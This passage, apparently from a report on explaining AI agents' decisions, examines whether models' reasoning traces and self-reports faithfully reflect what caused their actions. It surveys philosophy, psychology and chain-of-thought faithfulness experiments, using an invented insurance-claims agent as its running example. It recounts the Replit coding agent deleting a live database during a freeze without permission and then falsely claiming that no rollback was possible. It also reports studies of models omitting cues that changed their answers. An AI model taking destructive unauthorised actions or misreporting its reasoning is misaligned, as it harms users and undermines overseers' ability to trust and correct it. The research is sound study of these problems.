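The investigators significantly expanded and revised their report after they gained access to more transcripts. OpenAI initially gave them about 285, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. At that stage, the investigators thought a word that appeared frequently in the messages referred to a phase of a project. On their third visit, when they had a much fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name.

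They also needed reasoning traces that people could read. Without these, they would have known that the agents had the flags but not why the agents hadn't simply submitted them. Many companies that use agents would have less evidence, because their suppliers show them only summaries of the reasoning or none of it.

Reviewing all 1,300 transcripts required AI help. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each transcript and about 195,000 hours for all of them, which is about a century of full-time work.

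The $400,000 in credits comes to about $300 per transcript, before counting anyone's time. The insurer's transcripts would be far shorter and cheaper to analyse, but somebody would still have to check the results. Spending five minutes checking the explanation of each of a million claims a year would take about 46 full-time staff. The insurer could more realistically keep a good log of every run and investigate only complaints, unusually large payments and a random sample of the rest.

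## Reasons that produced an action and reasons supplied afterwards

METR's explanation of the attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on reasons that the agents had written down before they acted. But a reason can fit an action perfectly without having caused it. For example, a missing invoice is a good reason to withhold an insurance payment, but that doesn't show that the insurer's agent withheld the payment because the invoice was missing.

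The philosopher Donald Davidson examined this gap in a 1963 essay about human action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, divides his theory into two claims. The first is that a person's reason for doing something consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The second is that this reason causes the action. Someone who switches on a lamp, for example, wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. If the lamp also alerts a burglar, she did not alert him for a reason, because she neither wanted to nor knew that she would.

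Davidson's argument for the second claim is that a person can have a reason and act in line with it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Suppose a manager has to cut costs and also dislikes one of her staff. If she dismisses him, both reasons make sense of what she did, but she may have acted on only one of them. Davidson thought the difference had to be causal. He later showed that even causation isn't quite enough, with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could let go, and this thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused him to loosen his hold, but he didn't do it on purpose.

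Something similar could happen in an agent. Suppose the agent writes so much about the missing invoice that the text grows too long, and the scaffolding cuts off an instruction to pay small claims anyway. The agent then withholds the money. What it wrote about the invoice would be one of the causes, but only because of its length. An investigator can ask whether the factor cited in a text caused the output, and how, without settling whether a language model has beliefs or wishes.

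### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is true. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced a model's output or an agent's action.

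Developers can easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful, meaning that they don't describe how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a program that learns from human-written explanations and then writes similar ones for a model's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles a person's explanation, whether or not the text is faithful. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge might read an explanation of a program's prediction that someone will reoffend, and wrongly believe that it describes how the program made the prediction.

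They also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by judging how good an explanation is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. A claims manager who finds the insurer's letter convincing has therefore learned only that the letter is plausible.

A post-hoc rationalisation is an explanation constructed to justify a choice that other causes had already determined. "Post hoc" alone means "after the event", and researchers use it for any method of explaining a trained model, including accurate methods. A rationalisation can also come before the action. For example, a model may settle on an answer as soon as it has processed the question, then write a page of reasoning that leads to that answer before giving it.

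In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 reasoning traces from four models. The experts attributed about 42% of the traces they considered unfaithful to this kind of rationalisation. The two experts agreed closely, but if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, their agreement shows only that both found the same traces suspicious.

### Timing, influence and truth

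People often fail to distinguish whether a written reason came before the action, whether it influenced the action, and whether it states the true causes. Four invented versions of the insurance claim show that some of these can be true when others are not.

| Case | Before the action? | Influenced it? | States what caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true account that the agent gives a week later | No | No | Yes |
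| A trace that argues for withholding payment but omits the postcode that prompted the argument | Yes | Yes | No, it omits the decisive cause |
| A trace that names the invoice but omits a smaller effect of the postcode | Yes | Yes | In part |
| A trace that names the invoice when the postcode alone would also have been enough | Yes | Perhaps | Depends on how the agent combined the two |

In the first case, the insurer asks the agent why it withheld the money, and the agent answers that its search found no invoice. If the missing invoice decided the matter, the answer is faithful, even though it came after the decision and couldn't have influenced it. But it may be faithful only by chance, because the agent might give the same answer about every claim without an invoice, including those decided by the postcode.

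The second case may sound far-fetched, but Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, observed something like it. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted cue, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option. They then measured how probable the model's final answer $A$ was after each step $r_i$ of its reasoning about the question $Q$:

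$$c_i = P(A \mid Q, r_1, \ldots, r_i)$$

If the cue had settled the answer in advance, $c_i$ should start high and stay there. In some small models trained on a larger model's output, it instead rose as the trace went on. The written steps were leading these models towards the cued answer, even though they never mentioned using the cue. In the larger QwQ-32B, traces sometimes did mention using the cue, but $c_i$ was high from the start and the trace hardly changed it. The experiment used quiz questions, so it does not show how often either pattern occurs in agents.

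In the third case, the invoice had a large effect on the agent's decisions in the imagined reruns, and the postcode had a smaller one. A trace that mentions only the invoice includes one real cause but omits another. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to leave something out, because an explanation only approximates the reasoning behind an output. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps separately for different tasks or kinds of input.

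Whether an omission matters depends on the question. The invoice is a good answer if the claimant wants to know how to get paid, but it can't explain why the agent paid someone else with equally little documentation.

The fourth case is hard to test. Suppose an agent withholds payment if the invoice is missing or if the postcode is in a certain district, and a claimant's file meets both conditions. Adding the invoice or changing the postcode alone wouldn't get her paid. An investigator who made one change at a time would conclude that neither factor mattered, when each was enough by itself to block the payment. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common test that has this weakness. The tester deletes the part of the input identified as most important in an explanation and checks whether the decision changes.

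Changing both factors together would reveal the rule but not what caused this decision. One agent might look at the invoice and the postcode together. Another might check for the invoice first and, if it is missing, withhold payment without considering the postcode. Both agents make the same decision on every possible file, so no number of reruns could tell them apart, yet only the first used the postcode in this decision. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, but do not defend, an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness: that two models with identical predictions must reason in the same way. The two agents are a counterexample, and only evidence from inside the models could distinguish them.

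### How well people report their own reasons

Davidson accepted that people can be wrong about their reasons, though he thought they rarely accept evidence that they are. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, looked for such evidence. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the interviewer suggested that position might have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

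In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. One pair was "ocean" and "moon", which the researchers hoped would make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably affected them.

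A third study helps explain where these reasons come from. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the emotional impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' accounts of their own reactions were no more accurate than outsiders' guesses.

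Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what causes what. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but wrong when it is something people wouldn't think of, such as the position of stockings on a table influencing which pair they choose.

These studies can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected mistakes. The stockings result also concerns a group, and some shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right anyway. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the study against introspection misidentify what introspection is about. For instance, a shopper might accurately report that the pair on the right seemed smoother and be wrong only about why.

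Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

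Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, so the researchers excluded them. That left 354 swaps, and participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. The detection rate was at most 26% when the researchers counted every sign of suspicion, including those that came out in interviews afterwards. Participants detected somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

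When the photographs they had chosen were swapped for others, people who didn't notice explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some gave reasons that could not have been true, such as praising the dark hair of the woman on the card when they had chosen a blonde. Others cited something that only the original photograph showed, such as a smile when the woman on the card looked solemn, so their real reasons had evidently not been lost completely. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

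These findings show that people can honestly give a fluent, confident reason that had nothing to do with their choice, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that a speaker knows the cause. The findings don't reveal how language models work, but models learn from huge quantities of human writing, which teaches them what people accept as a sensible reason. Models could therefore produce explanations much as Nisbett and Wilson think people do, from general knowledge of what usually causes what. A model may still have one advantage over the shoppers, because it can process the exact text of its earlier steps if they are still in its context.

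The study of the novel also suggests a control for self-reports. The insurer could show a different model the claim file and the decision, and ask it why the agent withheld payment. If that model also gives the missing invoice as the reason, the agent's answer does not show that the agent has any special knowledge of itself.

### The agent that "panicked"

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked in response to empty queries. The word "panicked" comes from screenshots that Lemkin posted online (SFist, 2025). According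 to Tom's Hardware, the agent admitted this only "when pushed".

A report is evidence of a cause only if it is more likely when the cause is present than when it is absent. The ratio of these probabilities measures how strong the evidence is:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{cause present})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{cause absent})}$$

If $R$ is 1, the report provides no evidence. For the word "panicked", the probability in the denominator could easily be high. The conversation contained a deleted database, an upset customer and a demand for an explanation, and people in that position often write that they panicked. A model could produce the same sentence from the conversation alone. Nobody can estimate the probability in the numerator without identifying a state inside the model that corresponds to panic and could have led to the deletion.

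The agent was also wrong about something much easier to check. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback, but he recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. This error is a reason not to accept the agent's account of the deletion without checking it, though it doesn't prove that the account was false.

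Engineers could check other parts of the confession against the log, which should record whether the queries came back empty and whether anyone had authorised the commands. They could then rerun the session on a copy of the database, once with empty results and once with normal ones. If the agent deleted the data only after empty results, they would have found a cause, and "panicked" would add nothing to the explanation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and let users plan without risking their code. These changes would help regardless of why the agent deleted the data.

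### Evidence of limited self-knowledge

Other evidence suggests that models can sometimes report their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, sets four conditions for a report to count as genuine introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. That dependence must be internal, which rules out a model working out its state by reading its own earlier output, as an outsider could. The model must also represent that it is in the state before reporting it. A model that says "I am thinking about love" only because something is pushing it to say "love" fails this last condition.

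Lindsey tested for such reports by planting a known state in the model. To get a pattern for text in capital letters, he recorded the model's internal numbers as it processed a prompt in capitals, then subtracted those recorded for a control prompt. He later added this pattern to them during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have worked this out.

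When a concept was injected at the best strength and position, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time, and other models did so less often. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the rate may be out of date.

Trials without an injection are essential because a model might tend to say yes whether or not a concept was injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which the model's instructions state that half of the trials are controls. The experiment scores noticing an injection separately from naming the right concept, so a model that reports an unrelated concept gets no credit for identification.

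A simple calculation shows how much such reports would be worth. Suppose a model correctly reports 20% of injections and falsely reports one in 2% of control trials. A report is then ten times as likely after an injection as without one. But a denial is nearly worthless. If half the trials contain an injection, the chance that one took place falls only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.98} \approx 45\%$$

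when the model denies it. If the claims agent were equally good at noticing the effect of a postcode, its admission would be a strong lead, while its denial should hardly reassure anyone. Even this comparison may be generous, because Lindsey used an artificial signal and told the model what to look for.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick. He made it appear that the model had answered a question with an unrelated word, "bread". When asked about it, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. He then repeated the test but injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's processing of the text before that answer. This time the model accepted the word as intentional, although the conversation was the same. The model must therefore have used its earlier internal states, as well as the text, to judge whether it had meant to say the word. The experiment also shows that someone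 who can alter those states can make a model claim a choice it never made.

A model's report on its own reasoning can be correct and still contain invented details. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey had no way to check whether this reflected anything inside the model. Models can also wrongly describe their own methods, such as how they do arithmetic. An agent might be right that an empty search result influenced it and still invent the rest of its explanation.

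### Training a model to explain itself

Developers might be able to train models to give better reports, but they need a way to tell which reports are right. If they reward explanations that people find convincing, they are training for plausibility. It would be better to check the reports against altered cases. The insurer could rerun thousands of old claims with different postcodes, record which decisions change, and reward the model when it correctly says whether the postcode mattered.

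Even then, the model might only have learned that postcodes usually matter for thin files and be repeating that rule, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students relied on general theories. To test this, developers could train a new habit into the model, such as favouring claims submitted in the morning, without mentioning it in any explanation. If the model's reports then began to include the time of day, they would depend on the model's own workings.

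Training can also affect whether a model reports what it detects. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in these exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse requests did better. He also speculates that models with more self-knowledge might become better at deception.

### Predicting behaviour from a self-report

A self-report can be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do, even if nobody knows how the model produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, in which people guess the model's decision from only the input and an explanation. A harder version for self-reports uses altered cases. After the agent decides a claim and explains why, the tester changes the file, and a person or another model predicts the new decision, first without the explanation and then with it.

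If the predictor is right in a share $a_0$ of cases without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the improvement as a share of what was possible is

$$G = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

Suppose the agent's explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 85%. They remove half of its errors, so $G$ is 0.5. Now suppose a different model, which saw only the files and the decisions, writes explanations that raise accuracy from 70% to 82%. Its $G$ would be 0.4. Most of the benefit of the agent's explanations would then have come from sensible guesses about claims, and only a little from anything the agent knew about itself. Lindsey mentions earlier research in which models showed some ability to predict their own behaviour, so an agent's explanations could have an advantage over an outsider's.

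Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating people's performance with an explanation as proof that the explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. A test in which people predict the system's decisions on altered cases is harder to fool in this way, because a hint about whether the first answer was right doesn't reveal how the system would decide if the postcode changed. The tester also has to keep the new decision out of the explanation.

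The result depends heavily on which changes the tester makes. If only five of 100 altered files have a different postcode, the rule "no invoice, no payment" might score 95% while leaving out postcode, the one factor the claimant suspects. The insurer should therefore report the results for each kind of change separately.

If the insurer already suspects a factor, such as the postcode, it doesn't need the self-report, because the reruns that would check the report also show whether the factor affected the decision. Self-reports are more useful for suggesting new factors to test, since a false lead would waste only the reruns.

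## Experiments on whether reasoning traces are faithful

An agent writes its reasoning trace before it acts, so the trace, unlike a later self-report, can influence the action. To test whether a trace is also true, researchers set up cases in which they already know something about the cause of an answer, and then read what the model wrote. They use this indirect method because there is no list of the model's actual reasons to compare the trace with. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) sorts these experiments by whether researchers change the question, the trace or the model itself.

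### Planting a cue

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without a cue that points to a wrong option. Lewis-Lim and colleagues, for example, used a professor's supposed opinion as a cue. If the model switches to the wrong option, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention the cue.

Suppose she does this with 1,000 questions, and the model switches to the cued option on 200 of them. If 50 of those 200 traces name the cue as a reason, the disclosure rate is

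$$\frac{50}{200} = 25\%$$

The calculation excludes the other 800 questions because the cue didn't change the answer. Some of the 200 switches might also have happened without the cue, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If 30 of them would have, the cue caused only 170 switches, and the disclosure rate rises to about 29%. The researcher could estimate the number of accidental switches by asking every question twice without the cue.

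Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or by arranging the worked examples so that the position of the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their traces gave other reasons for those answers.

Chen, Benton and colleagues then tested models trained to reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue in 25% of the answers the cue had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that a trace is complete. With further training that rewarded correct answers, disclosure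 rose only modestly and then levelled off.

### Why one model gets several disclosure rates

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of cue, and judged the traces for five of those kinds. The models disclosed the cue for 69.7% of the 10,276 changed answers. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not disclose the cue consistently more often.

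DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had reported for it. Young suggests that his more explicit cues were one reason. Chen and colleagues had used a snippet of Python code to hint at what an automatic grader would accept, while Young stated in plain English which letter the grader expected. The company hosting R1 may also have updated it between the two studies, and Young's judge used a broader definition of disclosure.

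The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young classified the same traces in two ways. The first method searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as disclosure, and passed only the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. This gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The second, which produced the main figure of 69.7%, used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the answer in each trace depended on the cue.

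For the cue about a professor's opinion, the word search and panel gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. A trace might mention the professor, set the opinion aside, and then argue for the professor's option on other grounds. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on what the reader wants to know. Any mention would help an auditor looking for leads, but such a trace would mislead a customer who wants the reason for a decision.

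The mix of cues also affects the overall figure. The models disclosed 79.4% of cues that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of cues saying that the model had chosen the suggested option in an earlier conversation. Two kinds of cue with high disclosure rates, unauthorised access and the automatic grader, together account for 59% of changed answers. If each of the five kinds of cue counted equally, the average would be about 63%.

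Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found an even larger difference between kinds of cue. They gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the insurance claims agent had learned from its training data that postcodes help to predict fraud, the claimant's postcode might work more like a helpful hint than a suspicious one, and the agent might use it without saying so.

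Disclosure rates determine how reassuring a trace is when it doesn't mention a suspected cause. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the postcode influenced a decision, and the agent never names the postcode as a reason when it had no influence. If the agent discloses 25% of such influences, a trace that omits the postcode reduces the chance only to

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80} \approx 16\%$$

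At a disclosure rate of 75%, the chance would fall to about 6%. But the auditor can't use either rate from an experiment with quiz questions, because the rates vary so much between cues. She would have to put different postcodes in real claim files and count the disclosures.

### The reasoning and the final answer

Young also searched for mentions of the cue in the reasoning traces and in the final answers that users see. On average, about 87.5% of traces contained a relevant word, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. The difference was starkest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the cue in 93% of its traces and none of its final answers.

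Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and people rarely expect them to discuss the wording of the question. Either way, the user doesn't see the information. The insurer's letter to the claimant resembles a final answer, so it could cite the invoice as the reason even if the trace had openly discussed her postcode. An insurer that can see the trace should compare the letter with it before sending the letter.

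### Asking the same question both ways

A planted cue is artificial, and a model might be more or less candid about biases that nobody planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such biases by asking models ordinary factual questions in both directions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" If X and Y differ in size, exactly one answer should be yes, so a model that keeps answering no to both must be giving bad reasons for at least one.

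One pair of questions tested whether the model could tell which is farther south, the Ajay River in India or Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" was not meaningful for places on different continents.

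A few inconsistent answers could be chance, so the researchers asked each question ten times and set strict conditions for counting a pair as inconsistent. First, the model's accuracy on the two questions must differ by at least 50 percentage points. For example, if the right answers are yes and then no, a model that answers yes nine times to the first question and seven times to the second is right 90% of the time on one and 30% on the other, a gap of 60 points. The model must also lean towards yes or no across all similar questions, and its errors on the question it gets wrong more often must go in the same direction.

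Across 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini met these conditions most often, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Rates were much lower for more capable models, at 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly, to 0.25%, with a much larger budget. With the smaller budget, it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, while with the larger one it went on to invent reasons for a yes or a no.

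### Why the published rates fell

In an early abstract of the paper, Arcuschin and colleagues reported far higher figures of 30.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.6% for ChatGPT-4o. The latest version gives 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 0.37% for R1 and 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o.

The reported rates fell mainly because the researchers replaced the questions. The old set included ambiguous comparisons, in which a model could answer yes or no to both questions without contradicting itself, and others in which the difference was within the measurement uncertainty. In the new set, the two values have to differ by at least 5% of the full range for that property, and the researchers inspected samples by hand in five rounds to remove remaining ambiguities. Arcuschin and colleagues report that these changes lowered the range across models from 3.2–19.6% to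 0.04–13.5%. The early figure of 30.6% is above even the older range, so the first version must also have differed in some other way.

Some questions are still ambiguous. For example, Spanish Wikipedia gives the area of Mérida as about 27 square kilometres, and English Wikipedia gives it as about 59. One of the researchers checked a sample of 300 pairs and judged 2% ambiguous. This can't explain a rate of 13%, but it is higher than the rates of all the best models, so ambiguous questions could in principle account for everything the test found in those models.

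Different wording may have caused some of the contradictions by leading a model to recall different facts and then reason soundly from them. In about half of a typical model's contradictory pairs, only the facts changed. In another 18%, as with the salt flat, the model used the same facts both times but switched its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. The lean towards yes or no could also be partly detected inside the model before it began to reason.

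These tests can give very different impressions of a single model. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Experiment | Result for DeepSeek-R1 | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% disclosed | Answers that a cue changed |
| Young, Claude as judge | 74.8% disclosed | Answers that a cue changed |
| Young, word search and panel | 94.8% disclosed | Answers that a cue changed |
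| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | Under 2% disclosed | Helpful hints |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 0.37% contradictory | All pairs of questions |

The last figure looks far better than the others partly because it is a share of all pairs, and in the great majority of them no bias affected the answer. In the example of 1,000 questions, 150 traces omitted the cue that had changed the answer, which is 75% of the changed answers but 15% of all questions. The contradictory-question test also misses any influence that doesn't push a model towards yes or no, so 0.37% is not an estimate of how often R1's traces are unfaithful.

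### Skipped steps in difficult mathematics

A trace can also be unfaithful because its steps don't support its conclusion. Shen and colleagues call this a spurious reasoning chain, in which the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for something similar in models' solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for $n = 1$ and tried one example for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger $n$. The answer, $n = 1$, was correct, but the trace contained no such examination. In a separate conversation,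 the same model labelled the step obviously invalid.

In all three pairs the researchers compared, the model with extended reasoning took fewer of these shortcuts than the model without it. A trace that claims a check which appears nowhere in the record is a problem for an auditor, even if the shortcuts are just bad proofs that don't necessarily misreport how the model reached its answer. If the claims agent wrote that it had carefully compared the file with the policy, the insurer would need to find that comparison in the log.

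### Cutting and altering the trace

Another approach is to leave the question alone and interfere with the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, introduced several ways of doing this. In the simplest, the researchers cut a trace off after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. If $a_k$ is the answer after $k$ sentences and $a_n$ is the answer after the full trace of $n$ sentences, they measure how often the two match:

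$$m_k = P(a_k = a_n)$$

Suppose a model writes five-sentence traces for 100 questions and has to give an answer after each sentence. If 95 of its answers after the first sentence match its final answers, the model had probably settled on most answers before writing the other four sentences. If only 30 match after the first sentence and 90 after the fourth, the model seems to have worked out its answers along the way. Lanham and colleagues also paraphrased traces and inserted mistakes into them. They found that the trace's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

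Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace may influence the answer without being faithful, and that it can be faithful even if it was written after the answer was settled. The survey of 2025 nevertheless takes a changed answer as a sign that the trace is faithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the traces of some small models steadily raised the probability of the cued answer but never mentioned the cue. Cutting those traces short would have changed the answer, so they would have counted as faithful by the survey's criterion.

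Two tests of whether a model relies on its reasoning trace, removing the trace and replacing it with a wrong one, can give opposite results for the same model. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran both tests on five small models and four tasks in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. When they replaced the trace with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models rarely needed their traces. But on a task that involved spotting anachronisms in statements about history, every model changed more than half of its answers when given a trace with a mistake that implied the opposite answer.

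The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to answer without a trace and still follow a misleading one it is given. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether a model needs its reasoning and whether mistaken reasoning constrains what it writes next. For an agent, the effect of mistaken reasoning matters for security as well as explanation, because anyone who could alter the stored trace during a run might be able to change the agent's action.

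Researchers can also test one step at a time. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that corrupts a single step, removes everything after it and measures the effect on the answer. Repeating this for every step shows which one influences the answer most. The study used only questions that the model had answered correctly, to separate failures of reasoning from failures at the task. It therefore doesn't cover wrong answers, which are usually what matter most to people contesting decisions.

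### When the test changes what it measures

All these methods rest on the assumption that a model treats an altered trace the same way as its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tested that assumption by having GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers. To calculate 111 + 435, the model would add 400, then 30, then 5, and write each subtotal.

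The researchers changed one digit in such a trace. If the model had written that 111 + 400 = 511, they might change the next line to begin "611 + 30". A model that relied on this line would continue with 641, while one that had worked out the subtotal another way would still write 541. On average across the steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even at the end, when it only had to copy the sum from the line above, it copied the altered sum only about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

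This could mean that many of the written steps played no part in the calculation, which is the usual reading, or that the model normally relied on the subtotal and stopped doing so only because the alteration made it wrong. The second explanation is plausible because the model could often detect the alteration. When the researchers let it continue writing after the altered digit, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of 60 traces that they labelled by hand. In 14 others, it reached the right answer by ignoring the error or by inserting an odd extra step to get around it.

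Kang and colleagues controlled the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the current one. They recorded attention patterns from ordinary additions and imposed them on runs with an altered digit, which prevented the model from shifting its attention away from the error. For the second subtotal, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. As a control, they imposed patterns from other runs with altered digits, and the figure was 14.7%. Fixing the attention pattern therefore wasn't enough to produce the effect; the pattern had to come from ordinary additions.

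This is a serious objection to tests that alter steps, because they could make a trace look unfaithful even though the model had used it. An engineer at the insurer might change "no invoice found" to "invoice found" in the middle of a claims trace and see the agent withhold payment anyway. That wouldn't prove that the original sentence had no effect, because the search result in the agent's context still shows no invoice, and the agent could have gone back to it after the contradiction.

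The attention patterns that the remedy imposes are artificial too. Kang and colleagues cite work showing that an intervention can activate a pathway that a model doesn't ordinarily use, so the 73.3% figure might overstate how much the model normally relies on its subtotals. Their main experiments also cover only one small model and one easy task, so they show that the side effect exists but not how common it is.

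### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

If a model has already chosen its answer before it starts writing its reasoning trace, there may be signs of that choice inside the model. Cox and colleagues looked for these signs in two Gemma 2 models from Google and three Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, each with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The models answered questions such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

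For each question, the researchers recorded the model's internal numbers at the last token before the reasoning, a list that can be written as a vector $\mathbf{x}$. They averaged these vectors separately for questions on which the model later answered yes and no, then took the difference:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

A new question whose vector points in roughly the same direction as $\mathbf{w}$ should end in yes. They measured how well this works by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen question ending in yes scores higher than one ending in no. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. On anachronisms and on judgements about acceptable social behaviour, the probability was above 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

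Prediction alone doesn't show that the reasoning was a formality. If a question is easy, an observer can predict the answer of anyone who reasons well. Cox and colleagues therefore tried to change the answers by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the internal numbers while the model wrote:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \mathbf{w}$$

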